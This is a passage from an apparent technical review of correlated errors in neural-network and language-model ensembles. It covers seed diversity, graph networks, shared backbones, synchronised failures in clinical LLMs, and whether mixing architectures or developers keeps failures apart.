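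A weakness common to the networks explains their shared errors better than images that are hard for everyone. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the average error consistency between a ResNet-50 and the volunteers was 0.068, compared with 0.331 among the volunteers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ensembles of convolutional networks may be less effective than hoped.

The value of 0.793 is the highest among 120 pairs and was measured on only 160 images, so it probably overstates the typical overlap. Like Mania and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so for some of the shared errors the networks may have chosen different wrong labels. Even so, the results contradict the idea that networks make unrelated errors on unfamiliar inputs.

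### Five seeds in an engineering simulation

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies an ensemble of five networks that differ only in their random seed. They predict air pressure and friction at points on a car's surface. Because these predictions are numbers, the spread among members can be compared directly with the size of the error.

If the spread of the members' predictions measures the error correctly, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of their average should contain the true value 95% of the time. It contained the true value at only 68% of points. If the five predictions at each point had been independent draws from a bell curve centred on the true value, averaging would have cancelled much of the error, and the interval would have missed only one or two points in a hundred. It missed 32 in a hundred, so the members must often have been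 wrong in the same direction.

The spread still ranked points by error moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. Multiplying it by a factor of roughly three, fitted on separate cars of the same type, brought coverage to about 95%, where it stayed on two unfamiliar body styles.

The members also disagreed more on unfamiliar cars, but not in proportion to their error. The networks had trained only on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. On estate cars, the error in predicted pressure grew by 35%, while the spread of the members' predictions grew by 11%. Mean spread distinguished estates from fastbacks well (AUROC 0.88), but it barely distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks (0.56), which are closer in shape.

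### Graph neural networks

Most of the evidence that different random seeds produce diverse ensemble members comes from images, and it doesn't carry over to every kind of data. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as road segments or papers that cite each other. In the usual design, called message passing, the network repeatedly combines each item's data with its neighbours' data.

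In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five graph neural networks and tested them on eight datasets. Earlier work had found that an ensemble of image classifiers gives the right answers about 20% more probability than a single classifier does. For graph classification, the gain was below 1%, and ensembles of ten did practically no better. On CiteSeer, a standard set of linked research papers, a single network was right 71.0% of the time and the ensemble 71.1%.

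The members' weights were not the same. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which wouldn't happen if the members had nearly equal weights. Their predictions, however, were almost identical. Vieira and colleagues call this *epistemic collapse*, and they explain it for tasks in which a network has to fill in values on a partly labelled graph:

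1. At items with training labels, the members agree because they all fit the labels.
2. Message passing makes predictions change slowly from one item to its neighbours.
3. The differences between members therefore also change slowly, and they have little room to grow before reaching another labelled item.

If the members fit the training labels exactly, the total variance of their predictions, $V$, satisfies

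$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours on average, $E_{\min}$ is the least variation that can fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled items well to the labelled ones. Members can disagree a lot only if their predictions vary more than fitting the labels requires, or if some items are poorly connected to any label. Consistent with this, the ensemble's largest gain among the regression tasks, about 14%, came on a dataset in which neighbours tend to differ.

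Vieira and colleagues tested networks that estimated traffic speeds on roads without sensors. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A single network scored 2.51 and an ensemble of five scored 2.39. Both did worse than a baseline that gave every road the same average speed and the same wide uncertainty, which scored 1.37. The single network was overconfident, and adding four more with the same tendency did little to correct it.

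Vieira and colleagues didn't test whether the small remaining disagreement could still identify errors. Their bound also doesn't account for training. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network beat the baseline on the traffic data, so useful uncertainty estimates are still possible with message passing. But results from image classifiers may not apply to graph networks.

### Ensembles built from one set of weights

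Some methods reduce the cost of an ensemble by making the members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, all the members use one weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ multiplies its entries by a pattern built from two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need five million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs about 1.01 million.

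In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that this saving removed almost all of the disagreement between members. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jensen–Shannon disagreement on three sets of images.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | Dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 with the strongest distortions | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
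| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were also close to those of a single network. In a smaller test on MNIST digits, its members had nearly the same weights and almost always gave the same labels. The paper that introduced BatchEnsemble reported better results, but with wider and deeper networks and much longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues say diversity still needs to be measured under those conditions.

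Even in the deep ensemble, more disagreement didn't mean that the members corrected many of one another's errors. They disagreed almost five times as much on the distorted images as on clean ones, yet averaging their predictions gave an accuracy of only 57.5% there, compared with 55.8% for a single network.

### Cross-validation folds mistaken for deep ensembles

In medical imaging, many published results on "deep ensembles" come from networks that differ in their training data as well as their seeds. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours, divides the training data into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part left out. This procedure, called cross-validation, estimates accuracy on data that a network hasn't seen. Researchers often reuse the five networks as an ensemble.

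*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) examined 14 papers on uncertainty in image segmentation. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation networks, each trained with a different part of the data held out. Such networks can disagree because of their different training data as well as their random seeds. In five-fold cross-validation, if a rare condition appears in only one part of the data, one network is trained without any examples of it. That network's disagreement with the other four may disappear once all five are trained on all the data.

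Kirscher and colleagues trained deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina, with the same architecture and settings. Accuracy was about the same. The deep ensembles had lower calibration error on all three datasets, for example 0.167 instead of 0.193 on the MRI scans. They were also slightly better at ranking cases by how badly the outline had failed, but not by a statistically significant margin. On the CT scans and retinal photographs, the uncertainty of the cross-validation ensembles matched disagreement among human experts slightly better.

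An engineer who cites a published coverage figure needs to check how the researchers built the ensemble. Disagreement among cross-validation networks measures something different from disagreement among members trained with different seeds, though it isn't necessarily smaller, so a threshold chosen for one kind of ensemble may not suit the other.

### Members that share a pretrained backbone

Many engineers no longer train networks from scratch. They adapt a *backbone*, a large network already trained on general data, to their task. Sometimes they keep the backbone's weights fixed and train only a small new part, the head, on top of it.

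When an ensemble consists of heads on one fixed backbone, a failure in the backbone can affect every member. If the backbone turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$, member $m$ predicts $h_m(\phi(x))$. When a melanoma and a harmless mole produce the same features, each head gives the same answer for both, and adding heads cannot recover the difference. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* describes a similar problem for a Gaussian process that works on learned features. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to features like those of the training data, nothing in the Gaussian process's input would raise its uncertainty.

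Adapting all the weights gives members more freedom, but they still start from the same point. Fort and colleagues found that random starting weights contributed more diversity than the order of the data. Members with a common pretrained backbone lose most of that source of diversity. Fort and colleagues also found that networks taken from successive cycles of one long run were significantly less diverse than separately started networks, which they attribute to the shared start. Those runs began from random weights, so they are only indirect evidence about networks that start from pretrained weights.

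Jain and Bates's experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of changing the seed and reweighting the training data. In networks trained from scratch, reweighting produced 11% as much uncertainty as changing the seed on CIFAR-10 and 30% as much on ImageNet. The figure was 37% for a pretrained language model adapted to sort news articles, and 66% for heads trained on a fixed ResNet-50 to recognise skin cancer.

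This pattern is consistent with seeds mattering less when members share a backbone, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The skin-cancer task had only 900 training images, and the choice of data matters more in a small dataset. A ratio also can't show whether the seeds contributed less or the data contributed more, and Jain and Bates didn't count shared errors. Engineers who build an ensemble on one backbone therefore can't assume its members will be as diverse as the networks trained from scratch that Fort and colleagues studied. They need to measure their own members' error rates, disagreement and joint errors on labelled data from the intended use.

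## Inputs on which every member is confidently wrong

An alarm misses common-mode confident errors, in which every member is confidently wrong on the same input. Few researchers have counted them directly, so engineers have to estimate their frequency from related measurements, such as error correlations at different confidence levels and counts of images that every tested network gets wrong.

### Error correlation and confidence

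In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) asked whether redundant networks could reduce the enormous amount of test data that automated driving needs. That depends on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated, so they trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise either handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 objects.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks ten times in each of eight setups, which covered every combination of three choices. The two networks in a pair learned from the same images or from separate halves of the training set. They had the same architecture, or one had an extra layer. Their random starting weights came from the same kind of distribution (the *initialiser*) or from two different kinds.

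| Training data | Letters: error correlation | Letters: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: error correlation | CIFAR-10: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91.1–91.2% | 0.73–0.74 | 72.1–72.3% |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 89.6–89.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 66.1–66.3% |

Each range covers four combinations of architecture and initialiser, so changing either made little difference. Training on separate data helped more, but the networks were still far from independent. At an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.58, two networks share 62% of their errors. Networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, which is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues say that every network learned from only half of the training set.

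They then sorted the images into eight equal groups by the combined entropy of the two networks' predictions. The table shows the error correlation in five of the groups, for pairs with the same architecture and initialiser.

| Group of images | Letters, same data | Letters, separate data | CIFAR-10, same data | CIFAR-10, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
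| Third | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Fifth | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Seventh | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Least confident | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Across all eight combinations, the correlation in the least confident group was between 0.23 and 0.45, still too high for independent errors.

This pattern looks alarming, but part of it is built in. When two networks give the same label, they are right or wrong together. If both have error rate $e$, and exactly one of them is wrong on a share $s$ of the inputs, their error correlation is

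$$\rho = 1 - \frac{s}{2e(1-e)}.$$

If two networks never disagree, $s$ is zero and their correlation is 1, whether they mislabel the same two images out of 1,000 or the same 200. Confident networks seldom disagree, because at least one would have to be confidently wrong, so we should expect correlations near 1 among their most confident answers.

The result therefore means that comparing the two networks exposes almost none of their confident errors, not that such errors are common. To estimate the number of silent failures, an engineer also needs the error rate within each confidence group.

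### Training networks to fail on different inputs

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks fail separately by adding a second term to the training loss. Whenever network $i$ gives an image the wrong label $\hat y_i$, network $j$ pays a penalty of

$$-\ln\bigl(1 - p_j(\hat y_i)\bigr),$$

where $p_j(\hat y_i)$ is the probability it gives to that same wrong label. If the first network reads a "g" as a "q", the second pays about 0.1 for giving "q" a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 for giving it 0.9. The penalty suits an alarm well, since it discourages the networks from agreeing on a wrong answer.

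On letters, a mild penalty reduced the error correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

The mild penalty reduced the correlation least in the most confident groups, where a reduction matters most for an alarm. In the least confident group of letters, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07, while in the two most confident groups it stayed at 1.0. The results on CIFAR-10 were better, where the correlation fell from 1.0 to 0.89 in the most confident group and from 0.99 to 0.76 in the next. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation directly, which produced negative correlations but improved the ensemble even less.

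They repeated the letter experiment with five networks. With ordinary separate training, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about six letters in a million. The averaged answer was wrong on about 8%, so in roughly half of those cases at least one network was right and its disagreement could have raised an alarm. The number of false alarms would have been moderate, because all five networks were right on 85% of letters. With a moderate penalty, the share of letters that all five got wrong fell to about 3%. With a strong penalty, it rose to 7% because some of the networks had become very inaccurate.

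Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as two-dimensional images. The mean error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the five letter networks, and the decorrelating penalty brought no further benefit.

All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, and the averaged answer was wrong on 11%, so disagreement could have exposed nearly three quarters of the ensemble's errors. But each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, and all five were right on only 39%, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have sounded on well over half of the digits. The low correlation between the networks' errors comes partly from making the task harder for each network. Five viewing angles are also a rough substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar.

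### Newer and larger measurements

These networks had only two or three convolutional layers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* gives more recent figures for a 22-layer ResNet and an 11-layer VGG, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Two ResNets with different seeds gave the same wrong label in 10.5% of comparisons and different wrong labels in 8.1%. For VGG, the figures were 11.2% and 7.6%.

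When both networks were wrong, they chose the same label a little under 60% of the time. If they had picked among the nine wrong labels at random, they would have matched about 11% of the time. The study also drew networks from the path between two that had started from the same weights. When two of these networks were wrong, they chose the same label about 80% of the time, which is a reason for caution about ensemble members that share a starting point.

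These networks are still small, and the figures ignore confidence. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They started with a ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the seed, the order of the data, the optimiser or the architecture. Error consistency with the original network was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching architectures made about as little difference as small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

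### Images that every tested network gets wrong

Meding and colleagues also counted how many of 13 such networks got each image right. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. The average network was wrong on about 31%, so nearly half of its errors were on images that every other network also got wrong. If the networks' errors were independent and the images were equally difficult, all 13 would have been wrong on practically no images.

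They then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a network trained to ignore texture, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. This time they called an image "impossible" if all but one model got it wrong, and 11.5% of the images met that description.

Wrong labels explain only part of this. Meding and colleagues cite an audit that found label errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation images. Even if all of those were among the 14.3%, more than half of the impossible images would remain unexplained.

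People can often tell which images are difficult for the networks. Volunteers shown one image that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong picked out the easier one 81% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. After removing images with known label errors, Meding and colleagues found that the networks were right on 64% of images with a clear main object and 37% of those without one. Accuracy was 61% for normally presented objects and 34% for very oddly presented ones. No single factor explained which images the networks always got wrong.

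When they removed both the trivial and the impossible images, error consistency fell sharply, often almost to zero. This suggests that the overlap comes mostly from images at the extremes of difficulty, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would predict. But the selection itself also lowers error consistency. With two networks, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only images on which exactly one is right. With 13 networks, the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

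The 14.3% is an upper limit on what an alarm would miss, because the networks may have chosen different wrong labels for some of these images or had little confidence in them. The figure would be lower for more accurate networks and higher for an ensemble of five, since only five networks, rather than 13, would have to be wrong on the same image.

### Why all the members make the same mistake

Some apparent errors come from the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gave 198 difficult science questions to four language models from different families, and on six questions all four models agreed on an answer that did not match the key. Two of those answers were right. In one, the models wrote "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". In another of the six, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same energy per gram. Such cases make shared errors look more common than they are.

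Wrong labels in the training data do more damage. Suppose annotators label every mobile crane as a truck. Each member learns to classify cranes as trucks with confidence. If the same annotators labelled the test set, this mistake counts as a correct answer, and only a fresh check of the labels would reveal it.

The correct class may also be missing from the training data. An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it has to favour one even if none is right. If an ensemble trained on traffic signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h is shown one for 60 km/h, its members may all classify it as 80, the closest match. The digit classifiers that mistook the letter "I" for a 1 made a similar error. Members are more likely to disagree when an unknown object resembles several known classes about equally.

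Misleading cues in shared data can also affect every member. If nearly all the cyclists in a training set wear yellow jackets, relying on yellow lowers the training loss whatever the seed, and all the members may miss a cyclist dressed in black. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes three AI agents that were looking for software defects and all misread the order of some bytes in the same specification. A more capable reviewing agent, which started without their context, caught the mistake. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a shared source can mislead several readers who work separately.

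Members may also extrapolate alike when an input is far from the training data. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, so beyond their data they continue in straight lines. Suppose five members learn the curve $y = x^3$ from plentiful points between −4 and 4. At $x = 4$, the curve's height is 64 and its slope is 48. If the members continue from there with slopes between 45 and 51, their predictions at $x = 6$ lie between 154 and 166. The true value is 216, so each prediction is too low by at least 50, while the predictions differ from each other by at most 12.

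*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that ensemble disagreement is measured without explicitly comparing the input to the training inputs. A separate check of an input's distance from the training data could flag $x = 6$ even when the members agree.

Sometimes the input lacks the information needed for a correct prediction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen video frames among the faults that can undermine redundancy. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty road, every member will keep predicting an empty road even after a car appears. The image is sharp and familiar, so entropy and disagreement may both stay low. Checking whether the image has changed could catch the fault, but adding members could not.

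Distance has a similar effect, because a lidar receives fewer reflections from objects farther away. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs one detector on camera images and another on lidar data, then sorts the labelled objects by whether both, one or neither found them. Comparing the two detectors' outputs can reveal an object that only one of them finds, but not a distant pedestrian whom both miss.

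### Synchronised failure in clinical language models

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured unanimous errors directly. They wrote or collected 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, tested 34 language models on them, and combined some of the models into four three-member ensembles that answered by majority vote. A *synchronised failure* is a question on which all three members choose the same wrong option.

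The ensembles answered under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, they received only the question and its options. In the retrieval condition, every model also received the same passage from a radiology reference site. In the third condition, they received a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, with one distracting sentence added.

| Ensemble | Closed-book: vote wrong | Closed-book: synchronised failure | Retrieval: vote wrong | Retrieval: synchronised failure |
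|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models | 13.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Three large models | 14.5% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 20.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Mixed sizes and developers | 20.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

Synchronised failures averaged 5.9% of questions in the closed-book condition and 6.5% with retrieval. Dividing them by the number of wrong votes gives the share of wrong votes that disagreement would have missed. Disagreement would have detected the largest share, about 78%, for the mixed ensemble without retrieval, and the smallest, about 31%, for the three large models with retrieval.

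Retrieval made the large models' vote slightly more accurate but also raised their synchronised failures from 14 questions to 18. The shared passage may have led them to the same wrong answers. But the four-question increase could also be chance, and retrieval reduced synchronised failures among the Qwen models.

The clinician's explanation helped much more, cutting synchronised failures in the first three ensembles to between 1.5% and 2.0% of questions despite the distracting sentence. The clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, so no hospital could reproduce this condition. Still, the drop suggests that many of the unanimous errors came from missing information.

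Wind and colleagues also measured each model's confidence by the stability of its repeated answers. In the closed-book condition, where models had no outside evidence, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. In the same condition, the four ensembles gave dangerous wrong answers with at least 80% confidence on 4.0% to 7.5% of questions. All 34 models got at least two of the same questions wrong, and on one of them 33 models chose a high-risk answer.

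Most of these ensembles combined models from different developers, so their members differ more than those of a typical deep ensemble. Even so, they often made the same mistakes. The models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did too, picking the same wrong option 87% of the time when they failed a question. Multiple-choice tests probably make such agreement more likely, because they offer only a few wrong answers and often include a tempting one.

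### Challenging a unanimous answer with evidence

If agreement can't separate these errors from correct answers, an engineer could challenge the answers and measure how much of the agreement remains. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a language model each medical question eight times. All eight answers matched on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On much harder, expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The eight answers came from one model, so this is a weaker form of agreement than that among separately trained networks.

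For each unanimous answer, the system searched for evidence against it, showed that evidence to the model and asked again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. The changes were caused by the evidence, because telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers.

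The difference is real, but the check misses most errors. At the lowest of these rates, it would flag 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 21 of the 646 right ones. Wang and colleagues improved the check by combining how many of the eight answers survived with how well the model's eight explanations supported one another. The combined system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, was wrong on 9.0% of the ones it answered, and would have to refer the other 45% to a clinician.

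### Measuring shared error through contradictions

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November 2026, turns the contradiction check described earlier into a measurement. It uses the term *false agreement* for a case in which two models accept the same false claim. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, they have made a false agreement, because one of the two claims must be false. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate of false agreement, and it can be calculated without an answer key. This minimum is called the *consistency floor*. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those 10, the floor is 6% and the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

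The missing four percentage points include consistent errors, which contradictions cannot reveal. The study proves that without assumptions about which claims are true, no amount of unlabelled data can raise the lower bound or rule out that everything the two models agree on is false.

The experiments tested 15 language models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on four sets of paired claims. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, which made them accept both claims of a pair more often, the floor caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. Without the correction, it appeared to catch 71% to 98%. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false in the median case, but the floor could establish only 2% to 11%.

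The floor works best on models that contradict themselves. It will be low for a model trained to be consistent, even if that model makes just as many mistakes, so a low floor isn't evidence that shared errors are rare.

### Reading the models' activations

The same study tested whether a model's internal activations reveal errors that its answers do not. It used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the activations. When probes replaced the models' own answers, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

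The study then trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. With the simpler of two kinds of probe, the detector's average AUROC was 0.82 on claims from the dataset it was trained on. On new datasets the average was about 0.65, and the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone.

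A simpler score needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranked claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to its decision boundary, and reached 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe. However, this score also measures confidence, so it finds shared errors when at least one probe is unsure and ranks those on which both are confident last.

The outputs of an ordinary image classifier can't contradict each other in this way, because its probabilities sum to one. Engineers would have to check other relationships, for example that a cyclist detected in one video frame doesn't vanish in the next. If every member consistently mistakes a cyclist in black for background, the ensemble will pass that check in every frame.

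## Whether different designs, data or developers keep failures apart

If every member of an ensemble has learned the same mistake, comparing their outputs can't expose it. Engineers traditionally address this problem with design diversity, which for neural networks can mean varying the training objective, the architecture, the data or the developer. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this works best when inputs hard for one method are easy for another. Only experiments can show whether real networks and language models differ in that way.

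Choosing members for their disagreement may make an ensemble less accurate and cause many false alarms. A weak member often disagrees with the others simply because it is often wrong.

### Training members to disagree

The most direct approach is to reward members for differing while they learn. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Each ensemble had three or four members with the same architecture. Their starting point was an identity that holds for the usual training losses:

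**ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity**

Here diversity, $G$, is the amount by which averaging the members' predictions improves the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average member loss and ignores $G$. One of their four modified methods minimises

$$L = L_{\text{ensemble}} + (1 + \gamma)\,G.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary training. Negative values of $\gamma$ encourage the members to differ, and positive values discourage differences. At $\gamma = -1$, only the members' combined prediction counts.

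The effect depended on the size of the networks.

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging diversity | better in 73% of 86 ensembles | worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in another 29% |
| Discouraging diversity | worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

"Large" here includes the ResNet-18, which is modest by current standards. Three ordinary ResNet-18 networks together classified 71.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Training that mildly encouraged them to differ lowered this to 71.1%, and strong encouragement lowered it to 70.2%. Calibration and accuracy on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images worsened in the same way.

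### Why forced differences spoil right answers

Large networks classify most images confidently and correctly, and on those images any difference between ensemble members does harm. If four members each give the right class a probability of 0.97, the cross-entropy loss of their average is 0.03. If training pushes one member down to 0.50, the average falls to about 0.85 and the loss rises to 0.16.

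When the members get an image wrong, a difference between them can help. If all four give the right class a probability of 0.20 and one of them moves to 0.80, the average rises to 0.35 and the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.05. Small networks make more of these errors, so they have more to gain from differences between members.

For added diversity to help, training would have to make members disagree more on images the ensemble gets wrong, but not on those it gets right. Abe and colleagues found that most of the test images on which disagreement increased were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. They point out that a method that created disagreement only on mistakes would amount to a perfect error detector.

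This matters for an alarm as well as for accuracy, because new disagreement on images that the ensemble classifies correctly causes false alarms. In an extreme case, the strong penalty in Gottschalk and colleagues' letter test reduced error correlation but also lowered accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

Networks that predict numbers are an exception, and encouraging large ones to differ did help. One member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, whereas a probability already near 1 has little room to rise to offset another member's drop.

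### Better members or more varied ones

An engineer can also add variety without making members worse, by combining networks that already differ in architecture or training method and are about equally accurate. Abe and colleagues built 1,477 mixed ensembles of four from 304 trained networks, which covered 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They compared these with 25 ensembles whose members all had the same architecture.

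Mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones when their members were equally good on average, but choosing better members made a much larger difference. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on distorted photographs and on images from another source.

These comparisons score the ensemble's averaged prediction, not its ability to detect its own mistakes. An engineer who wants an alarm might accept a slightly less accurate ensemble if its errors were easier to spot, but the total number of errors still matters. An ensemble that is wrong on 10% of inputs and detects 60% of those errors fails silently on 4% of inputs. If stronger but more similar members reduce the error rate to 6% and detection coverage to 40%, silent failures fall to 3.6%. If coverage drops to 30% instead, they rise to 4.2%. The published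 results don't include the coverage figures needed to tell which happens in practice.

### Mixed architectures and corrupted images

Different architectures seem most likely to help when they have different weaknesses. In *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, Filipiuk and Singh paired six ImageNet classifiers and averaged each pair's predictions on clean and corrupted images. The six were two convolutional networks, two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and two MLP-Mixers, which also use patches but have a simpler structure.

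The transformers handled heavy blur best, and the convolutional networks handled changes in contrast best. Littlewood and Miller's model favours combining designs whose strengths differ in this way, and pairs with one network of each type kept the most accuracy on average across all the corruptions. On blurred images, replacing one of two transformers with a convolutional network that was less accurate on its own made the pair more accurate.

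The MLP-Mixers produced some of the highest diversity scores, mainly because they misclassified many images that the other networks got right. Filipiuk and Singh warn that such scores are informative only when the members have similar accuracy. They also measured accuracy leniently, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among a network's top ten.

A larger experiment came to a less favourable conclusion. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch trained 14 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and tested all 364 possible groups of three. Mixing architectures usually did not make an ensemble more resistant to corruption. The members' average accuracy predicted a group's gain over its best member better than either of two diversity scores did. With majority voting, most groups did worse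 than their best member even on clean photographs.

The two experiments made different comparisons. Rosales and colleagues included every combination, however unequal its members, and compared each group with its strongest member. Filipiuk and Singh got their favourable result by comparing mixed pairs of strong networks with pairs of a single type. Both results fit the view that a different architecture helps if it is about as accurate as the others and fails on different inputs, and that a weak network mostly adds errors even if it differs from a strong one.

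Rosales and colleagues also provide some evidence about detection. They measured how widely three members' labels were spread, on a scale where 0 means all three agree. The table compares a group of mixed architectures with three ResNet-50 networks trained with a penalty for similar predictions.

| Images | Mixed architectures: ensemble wrong | Mixed architectures: ensemble right | ResNet-50s with penalty: ensemble wrong | ResNet-50s with penalty: ensemble right |
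|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| "Lines" corruption | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The mixed group disagreed more when it was wrong, which would help an alarm, but also somewhat more when it was right. It was more accurate on clean images (78.2% against 76.1%), so in this case the extra disagreement didn't come from worse members. The disagreement figures are averages, so they don't show how many errors had no disagreement at all.

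### Pushing members apart on unfamiliar images

Training could also leave the members alone on familiar images and make them differ elsewhere. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, do this with several heads on one shared network. All the heads learn the labelled training data in the usual way. A second set of images, which needs no labels, supplies a repulsive force that depends on how similar two heads' predictions are:

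$$k(f_i, f_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert}{\nu}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 when two heads give identical predictions on those images and approaches 0 as their predictions diverge, at a rate set by the constant $\nu$. Training pushes similar heads apart.

For a digit classifier, the second set can be images of letters. If no suitable images are available, Steger and colleagues cut the training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shapes that the labels describe. They report competitive results at recognising unfamiliar images, with little extra computation.

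The method avoids the main problem Abe and colleagues identified, because it doesn't train members to disagree about images with known answers. It also gives heads on a pretrained network a way to differ that doesn't depend on random starting weights. But the heads still depend on the shared network's features, and Steger and colleagues note that the pretrained network needs some safeguard against giving different images the same features.

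Repulsion also addresses only part of the problem of shared errors. It trains members to disagree on inputs that look unlike the training data. If annotators have labelled every mobile crane as a truck, all the heads will still learn that label. The letter "I" would probably remain difficult too, since the heads are trained to agree on almost identical images of the digit 1.

### Language models from different developers

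Language models from competing companies offer more variety than most engineers could create themselves, because each company chooses its own architecture, training methods and much of its data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how correlated the errors of such models are, using the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

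They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

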